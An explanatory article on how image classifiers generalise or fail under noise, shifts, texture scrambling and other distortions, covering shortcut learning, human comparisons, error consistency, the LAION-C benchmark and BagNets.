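# How image classifiers fail and succeed when texture, background, pose or style changes

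## Image classifiers, their test sets and the rules they can learn

Image classification means assigning a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as dog, clock or airplane. Since 2012 the leading programs have been neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that developers tune on large collections of labelled photographs. The best networks make very few errors on new photographs of the same kind, but their accuracy can drop sharply when a picture changes in a way that people hardly notice, such as a little added noise, a different background, a tilted object or a drawing in place of the photograph. Networks also correctly label some scrambled images that people find hard, so they do generalise beyond their training data, but not always as their developers intended.

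### From pixels to a class name

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel in a grey image and three in a colour image. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through a tiny case: a grey image of two by two pixels and three classes, cat, chicken and dog. The classifier holds four weights and one constant for each class. It multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results:

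score(cat) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b

The scores for chicken and dog are calculated the same way, with different weights. Suppose the three scores are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Scores can be negative and need not add up to 1, so a function called softmax converts them to probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The powers here are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to 13.09, so the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier outputs the most probable class, chicken.

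Training starts from random weights. For each labelled photograph, the training program computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the labelled class. The loss for the example picture is 0.37 if its label is chicken and 2.30 if its label is dog. The program then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the label is chicken, this step raises the chicken score and lowers the cat and dog scores in proportion to the probability that each wrongly received. Developers cannot train on accuracy in this way, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the number of correct answers unchanged, so the program cannot use it to work out which way to move the weights.

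A deep network has more layers between the pixels and the final scores, but the last step and the loss are the same. The loss depends only on the probability of the labelled class, not on whether that probability came from the chicken's outline, its feathers or the farmyard behind it. Training can therefore lower the loss by using any property of the photographs that correlates with the label.

### ImageNet and the 16 everyday categories

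Most experiments on this subject use ImageNet, an image collection that *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes in detail. Its makers took their classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning. They searched for each class name on several image search engines, in English and in translation, and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture contained the object. By August 2014 the collection held about 14.2 million images. In research papers, "ImageNet" usually means the smaller set for the yearly competition, which from 2012 had 1,000 non-overlapping classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each image in this set has exactly one label. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels. In the average class a single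 object fills about 36% of the picture, so a good part of what a network trains on is the object's surroundings.

The 1,000 classes work better for a competition than for comparing classifiers with people. They include 120 breeds of dog, and a person who sees a German shepherd will normally just say "dog". *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) therefore introduced a coarser list. It started from the everyday object names in Microsoft COCO, another image collection, and used WordNet's "is a kind of" relation to match ImageNet classes to them. Sixteen unambiguous categories with enough images remained: five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, oven, bottle, knife and keyboard).

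A network with 1,000 outputs needs a rule for turning them into one of 16 answers. The 2017 experiments used the category of the most probable class. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, instead added up the probabilities of all the classes within each category. If a network gives 8% to each of five dog breeds and 15% to one kind of cat, the older rule returns "cat", while the newer one returns "dog" because the breeds total 40%. Adding up seems fairer when a network splits its probability among breeds of the same animal, although it may also favour categories with many member classes when the probability is spread thinly across all classes.

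Geirhos and colleagues tested people under matching conditions. Each person saw an image for a fifth of a second, then a patch of noise, and then clicked on one of the 16 categories. The short display and the noise were meant to limit the brain's feedback processing, which standard networks lack. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

### Four families of model

Convolutional networks (CNNs) were the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters, for instance grids of five by five weights, at every place in the image, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. In a fully connected network, the simplest kind, each unit of the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network with five convolutional layers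 and 60 million weights. On test images from the 2010 ImageNet competition, its first answer was wrong 39.7% of the time, and its five best answers did not include the correct class 18.9% of the time. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) presented networks of up to 152 layers, known as ResNets. An ensemble of ResNets reduced the five-answer error rate to 3.57% on the ImageNet test set. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, became a common test subject.

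Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, cut the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of the lists of all the other patches. Distant parts of the image can therefore influence one another from the first layer, whereas each early filter in a convolutional network covers only a small area.

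Contrastive image-text models do not need a fixed list of classes. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained the two together on about 400 million captioned images from the web, so that an image and its own caption yield similar lists and mismatched pairs yield dissimilar ones. To use CLIP as a classifier, a researcher writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose text yields the list most similar to the image's.

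Conversational vision-language models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini, accept a picture and a question and reply in sentences, so testing them as classifiers depends partly on how the question is worded. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Llama-4-Scout the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and told them to reply with exactly one name, guessing if necessary. The study set Llama to always return its most probable wording but left Gemini on its default setting, which involves some chance, so Gemini could give the same picture a different name on a second run. The replies also lack the class probabilities that a conventional classifier supplies.

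Comparisons between the families are fragile for such reasons. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) traced contradictory results in earlier work to differences in protocol, and found that even the order of the images changed accuracy substantially. They also relabelled 625 ImageNet classes, allowing several labels per image, and the scores of conversational models rose by up to 10.8%. This need not contradict the five errors in 1,500 from the earlier check, which tested whether the named object was in the picture. A photograph correctly labelled "desk" may also show a monitor and a keyboard, but if only one label is allowed, a model that answers "monitor" is marked wrong. A gap of a few points between a chatbot and a ResNet is therefore weak evidence that they process images differently.

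### What a test score can show

Developers normally measure a classifier on images that it did not train on. They usually get these by randomly dividing one collection into a training part and a test part. This produces an in-distribution test, in which the test images are new but come from the same source as the training images. Technical papers call such a test set "i.i.d.", for "independent and identically distributed". ImageNet's test set is close to this, since its makers gathered the test images by the same procedure as the training images. An out-of-distribution test uses images that differ systematically from the training images.

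A high score on an in-distribution test shows that a network did more than memorise its training images, but it gives much less evidence about which rule the network learned. If two rules give different answers on 1% of the images from some source, their accuracies on that source can differ by at most one percentage point. If they never disagree there, they score the same however many images the test set contains. Distinguishing the rules requires images on which they disagree, and out-of-distribution tests supply such images.

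*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical case. A network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the network could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone. Testing on more scans from the original hospitals would not have exposed the problem.

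### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a much smaller example in which every candidate rule is easy to see. They drew 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger than the moons. A classifier could therefore separate the two classes without error using shape, size or position alone.

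They trained a fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 units on these images, and it reached 100% accuracy. Then they tested it on 2,000 images in which stars and moons could appear anywhere, and accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance level. A rule based on position would be expected to score this low, because a star placed at random lands in a "star" quarter half the time. A rule based on shape or size would still have worked on the new images.

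A classifier can apply the position rule with a single layer of weights, as in the cat-and-chicken classifier. Each pixel in the top right and bottom left quarters has a weight of +1, and every other pixel has a weight of −1. The classifier adds up the weights of the white pixels and outputs "star" if the total is positive.

A small convolutional network, trained on the same 4,000 images with the same loss, scored 100% on the training images and 100% on the moved ones. Its filters apply everywhere alike, and before its final layer it averages each filter's response over the whole picture, so position is hardly available to it. It is tempting to conclude that this network learned shape. The experiment does not establish that, since the stars in the moved images were still the larger objects, and a rule that counts white pixels would also have scored 100%. Excluding it takes another test, in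 which size varies:

| Rule | New images like the training images | Position varied | Size varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | passes | falls to guessing | passes |
| Number of white pixels | passes | passes | fails |
| Shape | passes | passes | passes |

An out-of-distribution test thus excludes only the rules that depend on the feature it changes, so a network that withstands one kind of change may still fail under another.

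*Shortcuts*, a popular account in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, concludes that position and shape were both valid solutions in training, and that there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. This is right if we consider only the images, but the convolutional network shows that a network's design can partly determine which solution it learns when the images allow both.

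Geirhos and colleagues use the example to sort decision rules into four sets, each lying inside the one before it:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones. "Answer 'star' whenever the image contains a white pixel" belongs here: every image contains white pixels, so the rule is right half the time.
2. Rules that fit the training images. A table that lists the 4,000 training pictures with their labels, and guesses on anything else, fits them perfectly and has learned nothing of use. The usual name for this fault is overfitting.
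3. Rules that also pass the in-distribution test. Position, white-pixel count and shape all qualify.
4. The intended rule, which continues to work on out-of-distribution tests. In the example this is shape.

A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails on out-of-distribution tests where the intended rule would work. Examples are telling stars from moons by their position and detecting pneumonia by the hospital token.

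Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on which rule was "intended", and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". If someone had wanted a program that reports which pair of quarters an object occupies, and had used stars and moons only as markers, the fully connected network would have been a complete success and the convolutional one a failure, even with the same images and the same loss. Researchers can measure whether a network fails on moved images, but calling its rule a shortcut also requires a judgement about what the network was for. For photographs of animals and furniture, that judgement is seldom controversial, because nearly everyone agrees that a cow on a beach is a cow. It is less obvious in medicine, where Geirhos and colleagues point out that developers may want a rule that is better than the human one. For most real tasks, nobody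 can write down the intended rule, which is why developers train networks on examples.

Choosing tests involves the same judgement. Geirhos and colleagues say that a good out-of-distribution test should differ clearly from the training images, have a well-defined correct answer, and be difficult for most current models. White noise fails the second requirement because no label for it is correct. The third requirement makes sense for researchers who want to find faults. But if they keep only the tests that models fail, the published failures show that certain weaknesses exist and are a poor guide to how often a classifier would fail under a change that wasn't chosen to expose faults.

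## Noise, blur and other distortions that people ignore

A fair comparison between people and classifiers should include changes that networks might handle well, along with those known to cause failures. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) chose twelve kinds of distortion for variety and applied most of them at several strengths, from an intact photograph to a barely recognisable one. The gaps between people and networks ranged from almost nothing to very large.

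### Twelve distortions and three networks

One distortion removes colour, and another replaces each colour with its opposite, or "opponent", colour at the same brightness. Contrast reduction pulls every pixel towards mid-grey. Uniform noise adds a separate random amount to each pixel of a greyscale picture. Low-pass filtering blurs the picture, while high-pass filtering subtracts the blurred version from the original and leaves little besides fine edges. Two distortions alter the coarse and fine waves of light and dark that add up to form any image. Phase noise shifts each wave sideways by a random amount, and power equalisation gives all images the same mixture of wave strengths. Rotation turns the picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The remaining three, called eidolons, displace parts of the picture to imitate peripheral vision, and they differ in how much local structure they preserve.

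Most of the experiments had five or six participants. Across all the experiments, people gave 82,880 answers, each after the 200-millisecond display and the noise mask. The networks were VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all convolutional and trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

People and networks scored about the same on greyscale pictures and on opponent colours. People were slightly more accurate under low contrast, power equalisation and phase noise. They were much more accurate under uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and all three eidolon distortions. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, the 2017 version of this work, gives exact figures for mild uniform noise, which changed each pixel by at most a tenth of the range from black to white. It used partly different networks, including AlexNet, the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues:

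| | No noise | Mild noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

VGG-16 was nine percentage points more accurate than people on pictures without noise but 31 points less accurate with mild noise, so its accuracy on clean pictures did not predict the drop. But it did better than people at 1% of the original contrast, where it still labelled 17.5% of the pictures correctly while people were guessing.

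People have a lifetime of practice with dim light and blur, but hardly anyone has practised on phase noise or eidolons. Geirhos and colleagues take the human scores as evidence that a visual system can cope with distortions it has never encountered.

### When every picture is a bottle

Accuracy does not show what a network answers when it is wrong. For that the 2018 study used response entropy, which measures how evenly an observer's answers are spread over the categories:

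H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of answers that name category i. An observer who uses all 16 categories equally often has an entropy of 4 bits, the maximum. One who uses only two categories equally often has 1 bit, and one who always gives the same answer has 0. The tests contained the same number of pictures from each category, so an unbiased observer should stay near 4 bits even when guessing.

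As the distortions grew stronger, people still spread their answers fairly evenly across the categories, but the networks increasingly favoured a few. ResNet-152 labelled almost every very noisy picture "bottle", whatever it showed, and under phase noise it favoured "dog" and "bird". In the 2017 experiments, AlexNet and GoogLeNet also labelled nearly everything "bottle" under heavy noise.

The bias also appeared in 2017, before the team began adding up class probabilities, so that rule is not the cause. The favoured category changed with the distortion and did not match the training frequencies, so the networks were not simply falling back on whatever was common in training. Noise seems to raise the score for "bottle" rather than just hide the evidence for everything else. Flattening the probabilities and drawing an answer at random from them would spread the answers out, but Geirhos and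 colleagues found that this reduced accuracy dramatically.

### Training on noise

If networks fail on noisy images because their training images had no noise, training them on noisy images should help. The 2018 team trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on the 16 categories, one network for each kind of distortion, with the strength varying at random from picture to picture. Each network beat people by a large margin on its own distortion. A standard network with standard training can therefore learn to recognise objects in heavy noise.

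A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels fully black or fully white, scored at chance (6.25%) on uniform noise, even though the two look much alike to people. Training on uniform noise barely helped with salt-and-pepper noise either. The experiment does not establish why, but a plausible reason is that salt-and-pepper noise leaves the other pixels untouched, so a network can learn to ignore pure black and pure white. That rule is useless against uniform noise, which changes every pixel a little.

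Training on many distortions at once did not prepare networks for a new one. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight image conditions each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. Each network did well on the conditions it was trained on, but reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the noise left out of its training. A network trained specifically on that noise exceeded 70%. They argued that nobody can train a network on every distortion, because the number of possible distortions is unlimited.

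*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested three networks trained with SimCLR, a method that needs no labels. SimCLR crops, flips, recolours and blurs the training photographs but adds no noise. Even so, these networks were far better on uniform noise than the other networks trained without labels, and also better on low-contrast and high-pass pictures. Networks trained with labels and the same alterations did just as well, so the benefit came from the alterations rather than from training without labels.

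Training on one set of alterations can therefore help with a distortion outside the set. Training that pushes networks towards using shape also improves accuracy on many distortions. But the more a network had trained against tiny perturbations designed to fool it, the more random degradations hurt its accuracy, and a quarter turn of the picture cut accuracy by 50%. The 2018 result is best read as showing that transfer between distortions is unreliable, not that it is impossible. People cannot reliably predict transfer from how similar two distortions look to them.

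### Shifts of one pixel

Far smaller changes than these can still alter a classifier's answer. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) took 1,000 random ImageNet pictures and moved each by a single pixel. In one version, they cropped a square from each photograph, as developers do in training, and then moved the crop. In another, they shrank the photograph, pasted it onto a black background and moved it there. They applied the same small change to every picture rather than searching for a shift that would fool the network.

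The most probable class changed for 5 to 14% of ordinary crops, depending on the network, and for 11 to 29% of pictures that were shrunk and pasted onto a black background. Enlarging the pasted picture by one pixel had a similar effect.

These results are puzzling because ResNet-50 has the same averaging step near its end as the small convolutional network that classified stars and moons, and that network kept its perfect score when the shapes moved. If a filter's responses simply move with the object, their average should stay the same.

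The explanation lies in subsampling. To save computation, most networks keep only every second response at several points between input and output. Suppose a filter responds only when some part of an object, say an eye, is exactly at its centre. Along a row of seven positions its responses might be

0 0 0 1 0 0 0

and, after the picture moves by one pixel,

0 0 1 0 0 0 0

Both rows add up to 1. The network then keeps only the first, third, fifth and seventh positions. The first row becomes 0 0 0 0 and the second becomes 0 1 0 0, so the network detects the eye only in the second picture.

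Engineers have long known the condition for avoiding this. According to the sampling theorem, samples preserve a signal fully only if there are at least two of them for each cycle of its finest ripple. An isolated spike contains very fine ripples, so keeping every second value loses information. The usual cure is to blur first. If each 1 spreads over its neighbours as 1 4 6 4 1, the two rows become

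0 1 4 6 4 1 0

1 4 6 4 1 0 0

and keeping every second value gives 0 4 4 0 and 1 6 1 0. Both now add up to 8, so the shift no longer matters.

In a neural network this fix only partly works, because most layers also set low values to zero. If everything below 5 is set to zero, the first row totals 0 and the second totals 6, so the two rows differ again. The effect of subsampling also multiplies across layers. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks in the study, the combined factor is 60, so only one in 3,600 possible shifts is certain to leave the responses intact.

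Training could in principle make up for this, since developers show networks randomly placed crops of each photograph. Azulay and Weiss found that it does so only for pictures like those in the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. Almost all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the face. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for pictures that closely resembled their nearest training images, but it did nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones, even with ordinary crops. As with noise, the networks had learned to ignore a change only under conditions fairly close to those in training.

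Three remedies had mixed success. With added blurring, networks' classifications still changed in about 15% of cases when the pasted picture was small. Training on a wider range of sizes and positions helped mainly within that range. A small network with no subsampling was perfectly stable and lost almost no accuracy, which supports the explanation that subsampling causes the instability. But it worked on very small images, and ordinary photographs would require too much computation. Perfect stability may not be desirable where photographers centre their subjects, because position is then informative and a network that doesn't use it could lose accuracy.

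### Measuring whether two observers fail on the same pictures

So far the comparison with people has rested on accuracy. Two observers can both score 80%, however, and fail on entirely different pictures, in which case they probably do not work in the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, an application of a statistic known as Cohen's kappa. It counts two observers as agreeing on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, they will agree by chance on a share of

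expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Error consistency compares the observed agreement with this expectation:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two observers are each right on 80% of the pictures, we would expect both to be right on 64% and both wrong on 4% by chance, so they would agree on 68%. If they agree on 84% instead, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Both then fail on 12% of the pictures, three times as many as expected by chance. κ would be 1 if they failed on exactly the same pictures, 0 if their errors were unrelated, and −0.25 if they never failed on the same picture.

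The measure, κ, has three limits. Two wrong answers count as agreement even if one observer said "cat" and the other "bottle". Observers who make identical errors may still use different methods, just as two sorting programs can work differently and return the same list. Unequal accuracies also limit how high κ can be. If a person is right on 70% of the pictures and a network on 95%, κ cannot exceed about 0.22, even if the network fails only on pictures the person also gets wrong.

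Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency for sixteen convolutional networks. One of their tests used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. On these images, error consistency was 0.331 among people but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people, hardly above chance. AlexNet, a much older and less accurate network, scored slightly higher, at 0.080. The networks agreed with one another far more than people agreed with one another.

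CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, has feedback loops that standard networks lack. Its error consistency was 0.711 with ResNet-50, one of the sixteen networks, and 0.066 with people, so at least this kind of feedback did not make a network's errors more like people's.

### More data, higher accuracy, different errors

The 2018 experiments could not provide such figures because each person had seen different pictures. For their 2021 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues therefore repeated the twelve distortions, showing the same pictures to several people. They also added sets of sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and photographs repainted in the style of paintings. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers, and 52 models took the same tests.

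The accuracy gap between models and people had largely closed, and the best models matched or exceeded people on most of the 17 sets. The number of training images had the largest effect. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on between 14 million and 940 million images outscored a vision transformer trained on one million. Transformers had some advantage over convolutional networks when both had the same amount of data, and a large transformer trained on 14 million images exceeded the human average. The comparison still favoured the models in one respect, because people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds and might have done better with more time.

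On twelve of the test sets, including uniform noise, contrast, rotation and the eidolons, more accurate models did not make errors more like people's. This may be partly because models now beat people on these sets, and the highest possible error consistency (κ) falls as the two accuracies move apart. That cannot fully explain the result. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was among the most accurate models overall but had poor error consistency, while CLIP did well on both.

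The other five sets were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures. People still did better than the models on these sets, and the more accurate a model was, the more closely its errors matched people's. On sketches, CLIP and some other models with very large training sets made errors more like people's than like those of standard networks.

It is still uncertain why such different networks fail on the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design. As evidence, they report that two networks with the same design but very different training images agreed less than two networks with different designs trained on the same images.

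### Distortions that the web does not contain

Another explanation for the 2021 result is that models trained on hundreds of millions of web images may have already encountered similar distortions. Networks beat people on any distortion they have trained on, and the web is full of blurred, grainy and badly compressed pictures.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019, and it became the standard test for distortions. It applies four types of corruption to ImageNet validation images, each at five strengths: noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults such as JPEG compression. The labels stay the same, so accuracy can be averaged over corruptions at each strength. These conditions were new to a network trained only on ImageNet. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) object that they may not be new to recent models, which still score around 60% or more at every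 strength. Many of these models train on LAION, a large public collection of web images, where Li and colleagues easily found pictures with the same faults. They also note that some training methods had improved ImageNet-C scores only because the methods resembled its corruptions.

Their replacement, LAION-C, has six distortions that should be very rare on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar average colour.
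- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short strokes.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other photographs.

LAION-C is about 70 from LAION on a statistical measure of distance between image collections, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it. The LAION-C paper also cites the lower scores on LAION-C as evidence that it is further from the training data. This evidence is weaker, because scores can also drop when a distortion destroys information in the image.

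Nineteen students took the test, choosing among 16 categories. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the earlier studies, and could earn a bonus for high scores. The table compares them with the best of 16 conventional networks on each distortion, and with two conversational models from 2024. The figures are percentages correct, averaged over five strengths:

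| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 |

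The strongest network, a large vision transformer called EVA, scored 67.5% over all six distortions, while the average person scored 47.0% and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%. Training on the exact distortions therefore cannot explain all of the progress since 2018. However, the best network's advantage over people is very uneven. On the first three distortions, the best person and the best network scored within about four points of each other, and people beat every model when the vertical lines were strongest. GPT-4o and Gemini scored below the average person on mosaic and glitched pictures, but both models are two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about the conversational models of 2026.

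The large margins on shapes and stickers require caution for other reasons. These distortions hide more than 60% of the object at the mildest strength and more than 90% at the strongest. Li and colleagues suspect that models then infer the class from whatever background remains visible, which would be a shortcut that happens to give the right answer. They also suggest that EVA benefits from training that involves filling in hidden parts of images. If so, covered objects were less new to EVA than they were meant to be. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. For another vision transformer, the study reports an average of 64.4% on geometric shapes in one place, but a breakdown by strength that averages about 12% in another.

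The team trained the same transformer on the six distortions to check that the distorted pictures still held enough information. Its accuracy on the strongest vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, far above what any person achieved. This repeats the 2018 finding with a modern network, so LAION-C will stop measuring generalisation as soon as developers train on it.

Li and colleagues conclude from error consistency on LAION-C that the best models do not succeed in the way people do. They report values between models and people of 0 to 0.4 in the main text and 0.15 to 0.45 in an appendix. Neither range supports so strong a conclusion. Only one person saw each picture, so nobody can calculate how consistent people are with one another on LAION-C, and on the cue-conflict images of 2020 the consistency between people was only 0.331.

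## Scrambled and texture-only images that networks still recognise

Most of the distortions discussed so far damage a picture's fine detail but leave the object's outline roughly in place. Others keep the detail but scramble its arrangement, for example by scattering a dog's fur, eyes and nose across the frame. People struggle to recognise many such pictures, but some networks label most of them correctly.

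### Turning a photograph into a texture

A texture is a pattern whose local statistics are the same everywhere in a region, such as fur, gravel or many bottles side by side. Describing one therefore does not require recording where anything is. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this idea to generate new samples of a texture from one example. Their method needs a network that can already classify photographs, in their case VGG-19, and never changes its weights. It has four steps:

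1. Run the example picture through the network. One filter's responses at all positions form its feature map.
2. For each pair of filters in a layer, multiply their responses at every position and add up the products. The totals for all pairs form a table called the Gram matrix.
3. Create a picture of random noise and compute its Gram matrices in the same way.
4. Move the pixels of the noise picture a small step in the direction that brings its Gram matrices closer to those of the example, and repeat until they match.

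If F(i,k) is the response of filter i at position k, the entry of the Gram matrix for filters i and j is

G(i,j) = Σₖ F(i,k) F(j,k)

Adding over k is what discards the positions. Suppose one filter responds to stripes and another to orange, and the picture has only four positions:

stripes: 2 0 1 0

orange: 1 0 1 0

The products are 2, 0, 1 and 0, which add up to 3. If the orange stripes move elsewhere, the rows might become

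stripes: 0 1 0 2

orange: 0 1 0 1

and the total is still 3. But if the orange patches and the striped patches are in different places, every product is zero and so is the total. The Gram matrix thus records that stripes and orange occur together, but not where.

The penalty in the fourth step is the squared difference between the two Gram matrices. For a layer with N filters and M positions it is

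E = 1/(4N²M²) Σᵢⱼ (G(i,j) − Ĝ(i,j))²

where Ĝ belongs to the new picture. The total penalty is a weighted sum over the chosen layers. The calculation is much like ordinary training, except that the pixels change and the weights stay fixed.

Gatys and colleagues produced little more than structured noise when they matched only the first layer. When they matched all layers up to the fourth of the network's five pooling stages, the new textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals, although the method sometimes failed on very regular patterns such as brick walls.

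They also applied the method to an ordinary photograph. The result kept small pieces of the scene intact but lost their arrangement. Units in later layers respond to larger regions of the picture, so matching more layers keeps larger pieces intact. A "texturised" photograph of an animal therefore looks more like a jumble of fragments, including eyes and paws, than a sheet of plain fur.

The method does not discard all information about position. Gatys and colleagues noticed that a yellow box in the bottom left corner of a source picture reappeared near the same corner in the generated ones. Some filters in VGG-19 respond only along the picture's edges, probably because the network pads the border with zeros, and these filters carry a little information about position into the Gram matrix.

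The method failed when they gave the network random weights, so they concluded that trained filters were crucial. *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) casts doubt on this by synthesising textures with shallow, untrained networks. It suggests that the earlier attempt may have failed because the optimisation stopped too early. Convincing textures are therefore weak evidence about what a network learned from classifying objects. Testing whether the network can still classify images without position information gives better evidence.

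### Classifying without positions

Gatys and colleagues computed Gram matrices for ordinary ImageNet photographs and trained a single layer of weights to predict the class from them. With Gram matrices from the last pooling layer, the correct class was among the top five predictions 87.7% of the time. The full VGG-19 network, which also uses the positions of features, reached 88.6%. Positions in that layer therefore add very little to accuracy. The arrangement of an object's parts may still matter, because a unit so late in the network responds to a large part of the picture and may already encode how the parts fit together.

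*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) reports a more direct test, in which an unmodified VGG-16 classified ImageNet photographs that had been scrambled by texturising. Its accuracy was 90.1% on the original photographs and 79.4% on the texturised ones, presumably top-5 accuracy, as elsewhere in the paper. Mild noise had reduced the same network's accuracy far more.

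Brendel and Bethge write that scrambling makes the task much harder for people, and their example pictures make this plausible. However, they report no human accuracy, so the size of the gap is unknown. The comparison also favours the network, because the method preserves the features a VGG network responds to. People might do better if the scrambling preserved the features human vision uses. The result is good evidence that VGG-16 needs little information about arrangement, but it does not show how well people can recognise scrambled objects in general.

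Some evidence suggests that Gram matrices don't represent textures the way people describe them. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) used 5,640 pictures of textures that people had sorted into 47 classes with words such as "striped", "blotchy" and "scaly". For each of twelve convolutional networks, they grouped the pictures into 47 clusters by the similarity of their Gram matrices, then measured how much knowing a picture's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its class. Perfect clusters would supply about 5.5 bits, and the best network's clusters supplied about 2.7. On this measure, that network's Gram matrices captured about half of the distinctions that people made, though a better clustering method might recover more.

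According to Brendel and Bethge, practitioners know that the synthesis used in the texturising test does not work for ResNets and DenseNets, another family of deep convolutional networks, for reasons that are not fully understood. De Paolis and colleagues ran it on twelve networks, including five ResNets and three DenseNets, and the quality of the textures still varied between networks. The 79.4% figure therefore describes only VGG-16, and researchers needed another way to test whether newer networks also recognise images without relying on the arrangement of parts.

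### A network that adds up votes from small patches

Brendel and Bethge built a network that cannot use the arrangement of an image's parts, and measured how well it classifies. The idea is older than deep learning. A "bag of words" describes a document by how often each word occurs, ignoring the order. Many image classifiers before 2012 similarly counted small visual features without recording their positions. The best of them included the right class in their top five answers for up to 75% of ImageNet images.

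The new networks, called BagNets, are ResNet-50s with most of the 3×3 filters replaced by 1×1 filters, so that each unit in the last layer depends only on one small square patch of the picture. The network computes 2,048 numbers for each patch, and a single layer of weights turns these into a score for each of the 1,000 classes. The network then averages each class's scores over all patches and applies softmax to the averages. A patch's position doesn't affect its weight in the average.

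With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the correct class was among the top five answers 80.5% of the time, about as often as for AlexNet. Patches of 33 by 33 pixels raised this to 87.6%, not far below VGG-16's 90.1%. The whole picture measures 224 by 224 pixels, so the smaller patch covers about 0.6% of it and the larger one about 2%.

The exact size of each patch score matters little. Brendel and Bethge replaced every score above a threshold with one and every score below it with zero. With a well-chosen threshold, the 33-pixel network's accuracy stayed within three to four points of the original.

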